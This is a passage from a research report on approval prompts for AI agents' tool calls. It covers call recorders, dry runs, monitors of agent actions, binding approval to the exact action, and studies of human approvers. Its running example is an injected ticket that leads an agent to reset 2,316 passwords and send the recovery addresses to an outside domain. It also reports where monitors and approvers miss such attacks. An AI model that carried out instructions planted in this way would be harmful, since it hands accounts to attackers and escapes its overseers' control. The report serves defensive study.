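The statement should therefore come from a record of the calls the agent actually issues, kept by a program the agent can't alter. Hossain and colleagues use a recorder that stores each call with its parameters and observed effects, and ignores the agent's account of them. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to results. They argue that a check based on the agent's own report of what its action changed would amount to the agent vouching for itself.

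Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 percent of attacks when they saw the agent's own description of the action, and 98 percent when they saw a card built from the actual call. With the card, they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part, so the result shows that the card contains the information an approver needs, but not that a person would use it.

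### Reading the call

The first step is to capture the call. Yan built a proxy for this, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and receives each call before they do. For ticket 4417 it might record:

```
update_users
  filter:   status eq "active"
  changes:  eyJwYXNzd29yZCI6...
```

The phrase "Update users to resolve ticket 4417" isn't part of the call. The prompt can leave it out or label it as the agent's explanation.

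A proxy misses anything that bypasses it. If the agent writes a script that contacts the identity system directly, the record may show only that a script ran. EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, does not start a protected action until it has accounted for every way the action could make lasting changes. An interface that relies on a simpler recorder should at least show a line such as "This script can make changes that we cannot see."

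The next step is to decode the long string, which is Base64. The characters shown decode to `{"password":`. Suppose the full value sets a password and a recovery address, and gives each account a new recovery address at account-help.example, a domain outside the firm. The prompt should name the password field but hide the password. Some values, such as hashes, can't be decoded. The prompt should still name the field, as in "Password: new value, not readable".

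The application then replaces internal identifiers with names. The call for ticket 4417 contains no account identifiers, but the list of accounts matching its filter will. Names can mislead, since two employees may share one and some systems let people choose their own. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for displaying cryptocurrency requests, recommends showing the full address beside any name and indicating where the name came from. It also requires the wallet to display a warning such as "Unknown token" if a lookup fails. An identity tool could likewise display "Unknown account" with the raw identifier.

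For a script, the prompt should list the commands in the version that is about to run. If one of them downloads more code, the prompt should state that the rest of the commands can't be listed in advance. Filters need expanding too. The one in ticket 4417 becomes "every active account", and the identity system can list those accounts. That lookup must itself be harmless. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) warns that a database command beginning with SELECT, which is normally used to read data, can still change data through the functions it calls.

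### Counting and comparing with a dry run

A dry run works out an action's effects without carrying it out. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure from text files, has long offered one. According to its maker, HashiCorp, the `plan` command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with what the files describe, and lists the changes that would make the two match. The list ends with a count such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". For ticket 4417, the count would be 0 to add, 2,316 to change and 0 to destroy.

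Terraform also marks values that can't be known until a change is applied. A new server's identifier doesn't exist until the cloud provider assigns it, so HashiCorp's sample output shows "(known after apply)" instead of a blank, which would look like an empty value.

For an identity system, the simplest dry run is a search that counts the accounts matching the filter. The search finds the action's direct targets but misses anything that happens automatically in response. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger (a database rule that automatically makes further changes) also inserts a notification. The notification doesn't appear in the agent's call, so decoding the call more thoroughly wouldn't reveal it.

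EffectMatch catches such effects by running the action inside a transaction, a group of database changes that the system can still cancel as a whole. It compares everything that changed with what the application approved in advance. If they match, it makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it cancels them. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three database tasks, using triggers to add an unapproved change, drop a row or alter a value. A rule that checked only the submitted command let all 27 faulty runs through. EffectMatch stopped all 27 and completed all 9 correct runs.

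EffectMatch locks the tables involved until the transaction ends, so if an administrator reviewed the changes in an open transaction, nobody else could update the affected accounts until the administrator decided. It would be better to run the action, record the changes, undo them, and run the action again after approval. Neither method works for an email or a payment, which the system can't undo once it has been sent.

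A dry run can also do harm if a connected program treats it as a real request. In Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, outside components inspect requests and may act on them. Under the design proposal *KEP-576*, Kubernetes rejects a dry run if one of these components hasn't declared support for dry runs. When a dry run is rejected, an approval prompt should read "Could not work out how many accounts this changes". Leaving out the number, or showing zero, would be worse than having no dry run.

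After the count, the application compares the old and new values. Users won't read 2,316 pairs of recovery addresses, so the application has to find the pattern. Here, the old addresses belong to many different mail providers and the new ones all belong to account-help.example. The application can't compare the passwords because neither the old nor the new ones are readable. Comparing the start and end states also misses anything the action changes and then reverses, such as a permission it grants for a few seconds. To catch those changes, the application needs a log of every write.

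The application should then pick out unusual targets, because 14 administrators are easy to miss among 2,316 accounts. It can check which accounts have special privileges, which belong to people outside the firm, and whether one belongs to the user being asked. These checks depend on how well the firm has labelled its accounts. An old employee account that runs the nightly backup looks like any other employee account, so the application should state in the prompt that it hasn't identified accounts used by programs.

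### Tracing the data and comparing it with the request

The dry run shows where the new recovery addresses lead but not where they came from. Hossain and colleagues track origins with a lineage rule. If an agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file inherits the recorded origins of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L is the set of things a file derives from, and under the formula it includes at least everything the file's inputs derive from. In the invoice example, `report.csv` inherits the raw invoice rows as an origin and keeps that origin however often the agent copies or renames the file. To be cautious, the rule attributes the rows to the file even if the agent read them without copying anything. This can cause false alarms, but it doesn't silently drop a sensitive origin.

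For ticket 4417, the rule would trace the call to every ticket the agent had read, which is too broad to be useful. A text search of the record can narrow the list. If account-help.example appears only in ticket 4417, the prompt can give that ticket as the source. If the search finds nothing, the prompt should display "Source of the new addresses: not found".

The application can now compare the action with the request. Hossain and colleagues' monitor works out what the action would do, given everything on record, and returns one of three verdicts:

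- Unknown, if the record is too incomplete to judge.
- Violation, if the predicted effect breaks a restriction the user set.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

The monitor is defined to check for missing records first, so it returns "unknown" even if the part on record already breaks a restriction. In that case, a prompt should display both the missing records and the broken restriction.

The monitor depends on the user having set a restriction. "Clear the tickets" sets none, so the monitor could label the call for ticket 4417 "allowed". The call would be a violation if a rule let only an account's owner request a new recovery address. Without such a rule, the prompt can quote the administrator's words and state that they include no request for this change, but the administrator has to draw the conclusion.

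Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 240 scripted decision points, half of them violations.

| | Flagged as a violation | Unknown | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 violations | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| 120 harmless actions | 5 | 2 | 113 |

It flagged 89.2 percent of violations (recall), and 95.5 percent of its alerts were correct (precision). Recall was higher for local violations (95.0 percent) than for cumulative ones (86.2 percent).

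The precision figure won't carry over to ordinary use, because half of the test cases were violations. If one action in a thousand were a violation and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about 2 percent of its alerts would be correct. The 240 cases also come from only 24 pairs of templates, each run in five variants.

A monitor needs a full record of the agent's steps as much as it needs a rule to check them against. With the full record, the monitor caught 86.2 percent of cumulative violations, but with part of it withheld, it caught 63.8 percent. It caught 60.0 percent when it ignored the links between files and their sources, and 20.0 percent when it kept no running account of earlier steps. Without the user's restrictions, it caught 37.5 percent, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking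 an action against what the user ruled out.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions with no person involved. Without the monitor, two agents built on small models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7, and each completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When the record was incomplete, blocking every "unknown" cut the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7 percent, so a system with incomplete records can't treat every gap as a reason to refuse.

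### Whether anyone can undo it

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The old passwords fail the first requirement because the firm has no readable copy. The recovery addresses can meet the first two if the application saves the old ones before asking and the administrator can still log in afterwards, but they fail the third once the attacker uses a reset link.

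Waghmare and Sufi use a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". They class changes to credentials and access as "hard to recover", and disclosure to an outsider as "irreversible". The mass credential change starts as "hard to recover" and becomes "irreversible" when the intruder opens somebody's mail.

Restoring old values can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi changed a file, let a second writer edit it, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. A method that removed only the first change kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a decision when they were on the same line. If the firm restored all 2,316 addresses on Thursday from Monday's copy, it would overwrite any corrections employees had made since Monday.

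An action can also stop partway. Terraform doesn't automatically roll back a partly completed run, according to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*. If the identity system failed after 900 accounts, those 900 might keep their new recovery addresses. The prompt should warn of this unless the system is guaranteed to undo partial changes.

Copying a label from the tool isn't a reliable substitute for this analysis. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints that tools carry, such as "read-only" or "destructive", with their own draft ratings of reversibility, and found that they disagreed for 118 of 481 tools. Their ratings aren't a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones. People disagreed about who would undo the change and whether outsiders might have seen it, which depend on the situation rather than the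 tool.

Listing what can and can't be restored is safer. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a system for agents that operate apps through the screen. The system's rollback window previews the steps it would reverse and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically, so that users don't assume everything will return to normal.

### The finished prompt

With all ten steps done, the prompt for ticket 4417 could look like this:

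| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What will change | 2,316 of 2,400 accounts will get new passwords and new recovery addresses. |
| New recovery addresses | All are at account-help.example, outside the firm. Whoever reads mail there could take over these accounts. |
| Unusual targets | 14 administrator accounts (show names) |
| Source | The new addresses come from the text of ticket 4417 (show text). |
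| Your request | "Clear the tickets." Nothing you wrote asks for new recovery addresses or for a change to every active account. |
| Undo | Nobody can restore the old passwords. You can restore the old recovery addresses from a copy saved at 10:42. Nobody can take back what an outsider reads in the meantime. |
| Not known | Which programs log in with these accounts |
| Choices | Refuse, or approve this change once |

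Most administrators could refuse after reading the first line. The other lines help when a call affects few enough accounts to look normal and the recovery address is the only warning. A genuine reset needs much less text: "Jana Novak's account will get a new password, as she asked in ticket 4402. Her recovery address stays the same."

This layout follows Hossain and colleagues' four design principles: quote the user's own restriction, show the exact action, combine its effects into one statement, and link every claim to its evidence. Like their interface, this prompt doesn't call the action a violation. Hossain and colleagues warn that users may rely too much on a confident but wrong summary. The administrator can check the summary through the links to the names and the ticket, though few people may open them, as Akhawe and Felt found with browser warnings.

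### Tying approval to what the user saw

An accurate prompt doesn't protect users if a different action can run after they approve. Binding means approval covers only the exact action shown and lapses if anything relevant changes. In the design from UT Austin's lecture, the system computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the action changes, and stores it with the approver's identity and an expiry time 15 minutes later. Each approval can be used only once, and just before running the action, the system computes the digest again and refuses to run it if the digests differ.

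Many products tie approval less closely to the exact action. According to Wang and colleagues, LangChain's approval function and ChatGPT Actions tie it to the tool, not the literal command. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a stricter method for company systems. When a call needs approval, the system saves the tool's name, its parameters and the records they refer to. It later resumes from that saved copy, so the parameters can't change in the meantime.

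Circumstances can change after a call is saved. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the firm blocks a supplier after someone has approved its invoice, so the approval no longer holds even though the call is the same. Terraform guards against this with a serial number that goes up whenever its record of the infrastructure changes. According to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, Terraform refuses a saved plan if the number has changed since the plan was made.

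In a busy system, strict binding would lead to repeated prompts, which would add to habituation. For example, if approval for ticket 4417 covered the filter and someone joined the firm a minute later, the filter would match 2,317 accounts and the administrator would have to answer again. The system could instead bind approval to the list of 2,316 accounts, so that a new employee's account would neither cancel the approval nor be included in the change. It would still have to check that none of the listed accounts had changed in a way that matters, for instance by becoming an administrator's account.

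The system should also compare the result with what the user approved. EffectMatch classifies each finished action as exact, diverged or indeterminate. An action is indeterminate if, say, a request to pay a supplier went out but the reply got lost. EffectMatch then blocks the steps that depend on the payment and doesn't resend the request, because that might pay the supplier twice.

### Why a tool's description isn't enough

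Doing all this for every call takes work. A model could instead read each tool's description once and label the tool with its likely consequences, such as "spends money" or "deletes something". Yan tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 the same tool names, descriptions and input lists that the three human labellers had seen.

On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model's full set of labels matched the human set for 69 percent. It got the main action right for 90 percent, so for about 21 tools it got the main action right but had missing or extra secondary labels. That could matter a great deal for "update users", where the main action is to modify a record and a secondary label, "handles credentials", identifies the danger.

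Simpler methods did worse. Matching keywords in tool names and descriptions identified the main action for 78.3 percent of the full set of 120 tools, and all the labels for 43.3 percent. Yan chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on a typical collection.

The model was also inconsistent. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. Yan then simulated users who had banned one type of action, and the model's labels would have let through 14 percent of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 percent. The reduction was small because the model was seldom uncertain, even when it was wrong. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The study didn't test descriptions written to deceive.

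Even a perfect labeller couldn't replace the steps above, because `update_users` has the same description whether it corrects one misspelt surname or redirects 2,316 recovery addresses. The effect depends on the parameters and the accounts they match, and Yan's model reads neither. An application can use labels to decide which calls to dry-run, but it can't use them to work out that a call would change 2,316 addresses.

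### Clear signing in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency developers are building a shared system that combines a description written in advance with the values in each request. A group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it as an open standard in May 2026, with the stated goal of "What You See Is What You Sign". The foundation's announcement, *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), names the Bybit theft among the losses that blind signing contributed to.

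The technical core is ERC-7730. For each function of a program on the blockchain, someone (usually its developer) writes a file that tells wallets what each parameter means and how to display it. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the file for Tether, a digital dollar, as an example. Tether's program counts in millionths, so a raw request to transfer 1,000,000 units becomes:

```
Send
Amount  1 USDT
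To      vitalik.eth
```

A file can also make the wallet display "Unlimited" for amounts above a set threshold, which would flag the kind of spending permission that many of Qin and Duan's wallet users signed.

The standard handles missing descriptions much as an agent's prompt should. Each file lists the programs it describes, and a wallet must check that the request goes to one of them before using the file. If no entry matches the function, Castillo and colleagues recommend showing "Unknown function" with the raw values.

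Somebody still has to vouch for the files, because a misleading one could make a dangerous request look harmless. Anyone can submit a file to the public registry, and Sourcify stresses that being listed doesn't make a file safe. Auditors can sign a statement that a file accurately describes its program, and each wallet decides which auditors to trust. In *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, one contributor argues that wallets need to distinguish a file that nobody has vouched for from one removed as malicious. Hossain and colleagues separate "unknown" from "violation" for a similar reason.

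Clear signing covers only the early steps of the procedure, decoding values and replacing identifiers with names. A wallet can correctly display "Send 1 USDT" even if its owner did not mean to send anything. Sourcify estimates that the format can handle perhaps 99 percent of cases. The format's designers kept it simple because wallets are small, isolated devices.

Agents' tools have no comparable registry, but a company that sells identity software could write such a file for its own tools. One line for the recovery address field, "Who can reset this password", would have helped the administrator more than the whole prompt for ticket 4417.

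## Which displays improve judgement

Only an experiment can show whether the finished prompt for ticket 4417, which looks better than "Update users", helps people make better decisions. The most direct experiment so far, published by Hossain and colleagues in November 2026, compared four ways of presenting an agent's proposals.

### Four displays of an agent's proposals

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of the four displays. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 proposals, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The proposals involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step workflow.

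The simplest display was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another added the exact parameters. The full log also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't state whether this broke the user's restriction, because that would have given participants an answer that wasn't in the log.

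| | Short description | Exact parameters | Full log | Consequence display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals were 31 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the short description. Adding information accounted for about 22 of those points. Reorganising the same information accounted for the other eight or so, reducing unsafe approvals from 39 out of 120 to 29.

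After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. So the display may reduce unsafe approvals substantially, have no effect, or increase them slightly. The interval for comprehension also includes zero. The evidence for faster decisions is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of about five seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

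The step from exact parameters to the full log has a different problem, because it added both the agent's history and the user's restriction. The two simpler displays showed neither, so people who saw them had little chance of recognising a breach like the one in the invoice example. Real users set such restrictions themselves and may remember them, so part of the full log's gain might not carry over to ordinary use.

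Participants made better decisions with the consequence display, but they spent about twice as long on each proposal as they did with the short description. For a developer who answers 50 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt would add up to about 14 minutes. The volunteers had nothing else to do, but a developer in the middle of a task might skip reading the display and lose the benefit.

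Participants approved fewer unsafe proposals with the consequence display than with the log, both for local violations (7 out of 40, compared with 10) and for cumulative ones (22 out of 80, compared with 29). But the display made no difference where the violation depended on a connection running through several steps, as it would if an agent copied raw invoice rows into a spreadsheet, pasted part of the spreadsheet into a memo and then attached the memo to an email. Participants approved 7 of 30 such proposals with either display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses such a chain too much, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The groups of cases overlap and are small, so the finding about multi-step violations is tentative and needs testing in another experiment.

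### Better judgement or more refusals

Users shown the consequence display approved unsafe actions least often, but they also approved legitimate actions least often, so the display's advantage may come partly from making users more suspicious in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI work, warns that a test rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors people catch.

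Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that every proposal gives the user some impression of danger. Harmful proposals give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user refuses whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. The sensitivity index, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two averages are, in units of the spread around them. The criterion, c, measures where the user puts the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

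d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful proposals that users refuse, and F is the share of harmless ones they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With the short description, participants refused 45 percent of harmful proposals and 8.3 percent of harmless ones. This makes z(H) −0.126 and z(F) −1.383, and d′ is the difference between them, 1.26.

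| Display | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact parameters | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence display | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

A d′ of zero would mean that people refused harmful and harmless proposals equally often. A positive c means that they leaned towards approving. d′ rose and c fell, so participants told the proposals apart better and were also more inclined to refuse.

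The same model can estimate how much each change contributed to the 31-point difference. If the people with the short description had only become more willing to refuse, and had refused 14.2 percent of harmless proposals, they would still have approved about 43 percent of the harmful ones. The people with the consequence display approved 24 percent. On this estimate, greater willingness to refuse explains about 12 of the 31 points, and being better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones explains the rest.

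These figures are rough, because participants refused only 10 to 17 harmless proposals per display. Even if all the decisions had been independent, the rise in d′ from 1.26 to 1.77 would be slightly less than two standard errors (the usual measure of chance variation), and the rise from 1.60 to 1.77 would be less than one. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole fall in unsafe approvals. People probably also became better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, but this is less certain.

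Qin and Duan found a much larger improvement in their experiment with cryptocurrency wallets. When they translated the requests into plain language, the share of people who signed the unlimited spending permission fell from 36.5 to 9.8 percent, and the share who signed the phishing request fell from 32.7 to 17.7 percent. More people signed the harmless requests, with the share rising from 61.5 to 86.3 percent for the login and from 57.7 to 92.2 percent for the routine purchase. Averaged over the two dangerous and the two harmless requests, d′ rose from 0.64 to 2.33 and the criterion hardly changed. Participants' rating of mental demand also fell from 67.8 to 42.6. The translation replaced technical data with English, whereas the richer displays in the agent experiment gave people more to read.

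However, the wallet screen also carried a coloured risk label, and participants mentioned these labels more often than anything else. Some may have obeyed a red warning without understanding the request. Labels can also deter people who don't understand the reason for them. The share who signed a currency swap that the researchers had classed as medium risk fell from 73.1 to 51.0 percent, and several participants complained that they couldn't tell what made a request medium risk. The experiment therefore shows that a translation and a correct label work well together, but not how much the translation would achieve alone.

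### When one proposal in a thousand is harmful

As in the test of the monitor, half the proposals in this experiment were harmful. Suppose instead that only one in 1,000 is, and that users keep the rates they had with the consequence display. They would refuse 14.2 percent of 999 harmless proposals, or about 142, and they would have a 75.8 percent chance of refusing the harmful one:

(0.142 × 999) ÷ (0.758 × 1) ≈ 187

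They would refuse about 187 harmless actions for every harmful one they caught. The figure is 185 with either the short description or the full log, and 176 with the exact parameters. The better displays therefore help users catch more harmful actions, but users would still refuse about as many harmless actions for each harmful one they caught.

Overall accuracy, another common measure, is misleading when harmful proposals are rare. In the experiment, it rose from 68.3 percent with the short description to 80.8 percent with the consequence display. If only one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, it would be 91.6 percent with the short description and 85.8 percent with the consequence display, while a user who approved everything would score 99.9 percent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related case for measuring sensitivity and criterion separately, because overall performance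 can hide a shift in the criterion.

Refusing 187 harmless requests to catch one harmful one is still worthwhile if missing the harmful one would do more than 187 times the damage of a needless refusal, as the loss of 2,316 accounts easily would. But the administrator would experience the needless refusals every day and might go years without catching a harmful request. Few people would keep refusing one harmless request in seven under those conditions.

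Psychologists have measured how people adjust in a similar situation, when they search pictures for something that is rarely there. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there. Both changes suggest a higher threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1 percent. Training doesn't remove the problem, since radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according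 to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

If approvals work the same way, users would refuse fewer harmless actions than in the experiment, but they would also miss more harmful ones. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts, so they probably refuse about 3 percent of harmless ones. At that rate, people with a d′ of 1.77 would catch about 46 percent of harmful proposals, compared with 76 percent in the experiment, and people with the short description would catch about 27 percent. The display would still help, and the number of needless refusals per harmful proposal caught would fall to about 66.

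Even this may be optimistic, because people may look less carefully when harm is rare. The review of baggage screening reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, and a user who does the same may never reach the line about recovery addresses.

Attempts to counter the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also raised false alarms. An employer could copy the method by planting several harmful calls in a row and telling staff immediately which ones they missed. This would probably make staff more willing to refuse calls, but no better at telling which ones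 to refuse.

Reading a tool call differs from searching an X-ray image, so the effect may be larger or smaller. Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with different shares of harmful proposals, which would settle how large the effect is for approvals.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A display can also change how sure people feel without changing what they decide. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Participants mostly judged finished answers rather than pending actions, but the difficulty is much the same because the evidence is scattered across earlier steps.

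The original record was long, and people missed small errors in it. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

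The researchers then tried three summaries. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 52 percent with a text whose phrases linked to screenshots. They did best with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, recognising 65 percent of wrong answers and accepting every correct one. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but not mistakes within a step.

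In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked the two. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence showed it had not. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original record. Half of the answers were wrong.

When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Their accuracy was 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the old. The paper's averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8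 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. With so few people, the gain in speed could be chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that false ticks may have helped raise confidence. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. The list of assumptions was more useful. Participants praised it for revealing choices they hadn't known about, and one valued the checklist for showing what the agent had failed to find. The "Not known" line in the prompt for ticket 4417 serves the same purpose.

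People's confidence and trust can also fall without changing their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that linked each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to its evidence. The display made people trust the AI less, but they didn't rely on it significantly less in their writing. A company that asks its staff whether they trust a new approval prompt will therefore learn little about whether they use it well.

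### Reviewing a spreadsheet step by step

A designer can show the agent's work as it happens instead of improving the summary. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each meaningful change. It explains the change, shows the formula and the cells it affects, and lets the user correct just that step. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and a similar one with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

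The 16 participants completed 53 percent of the subtasks with PISTA and 50 percent with the ordinary agent. They found 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the ordinary agent, but the count includes problems that PISTA itself pointed out, and with so few participants the gap could easily be chance. The difference in understanding was clearer. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, participants made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the ordinary agent. They also gave shorter instructions with PISTA, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again.

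Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Their data support the idea that taking part improves understanding, but give little evidence that it improves results. One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The study also lasted only an hour, and in daily use a pause at every step would add to the repetition that leads people to stop reading.

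Stepwise review would suit the invoice example, because the user could see the raw rows enter the file before anyone proposed sending it. The change in ticket 4417 is a single call, so there is no earlier step to review.

### When explanations and forced reflection help

Researchers were testing explanations for AI suggestions years before approval prompts became common, and many found that explanations didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task.

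Five studies with 731 people in total used mazes to test whether showing an AI's path helps people reject its wrong suggestions. A simulated AI, right 80 percent of the time, suggested which of four exits was the true one. Sometimes it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the path was highlighted.

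The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, left, up" gave the same path, but they took effort to follow and helped no more than having no explanation. When the display showed everything beyond the illegal crossing in blue, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

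A tool call with an encoded value and a filter is like a large maze, because a user would need several minutes and another program to work out its effect. The line "2,316 accounts will change" shows the problem at a glance, as the blue path does in the maze. Displays should therefore help most with calls that are hard to decode. If a programmer can already read the command, an explanation may only add text. Unlike a path through a wall, though, a change to 2,316 accounts is wrong only if nobody asked for it.

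Designers can also make people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

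When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64 percent of people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it, compared with 48 percent of those using a design that made them think. That design raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, but 49 percent of people working without AI found it. Making people think reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but much of it remained.

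It didn't improve overall performance because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, people also made less use of the correct suggestions. Some of the benefit came from people being more ready to disagree with suggestions in general. They handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mainly to people who said they enjoy demanding mental work. The others showed no significant gain on the full task, which included choosing a replacement.

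An approval prompt could use the decide-first method by asking the administrator how many accounts the ticket should affect before showing how many the call would change. Anyone who typed "1" and then read "2,316" would have a specific reason to stop. No published study appears to have tried this. Administrators would soon tire of answering the question on every prompt, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving such measures for the small share of cases where they would help most.

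### When the consequence statement is wrong

Every consequence statement shown in the four-display experiment was correct. In practice some statements will be wrong, because a record is incomplete, a lookup returns the wrong name, or an attacker has found something the software overlooks. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. It would test the most important assumption behind these displays, that users can still catch a harmful action when the display fails to reveal it.

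An error in the prompt is dangerous when it reassures the user. Suppose the attacker targets a single account, and the prompt describes the call as a requested password reset that leaves the recovery address unchanged, when the call actually changes it. The description matches what the administrator expects and gives them no reason to open the evidence.

People seem to read an AI's explanation least carefully when the AI agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one task, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so its explanation seemed to offer nothing new. The researchers had hidden an instruction in that explanation to pick the wrong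 option, and 87 percent of those who saw it didn't follow it. Across the study, people spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't.

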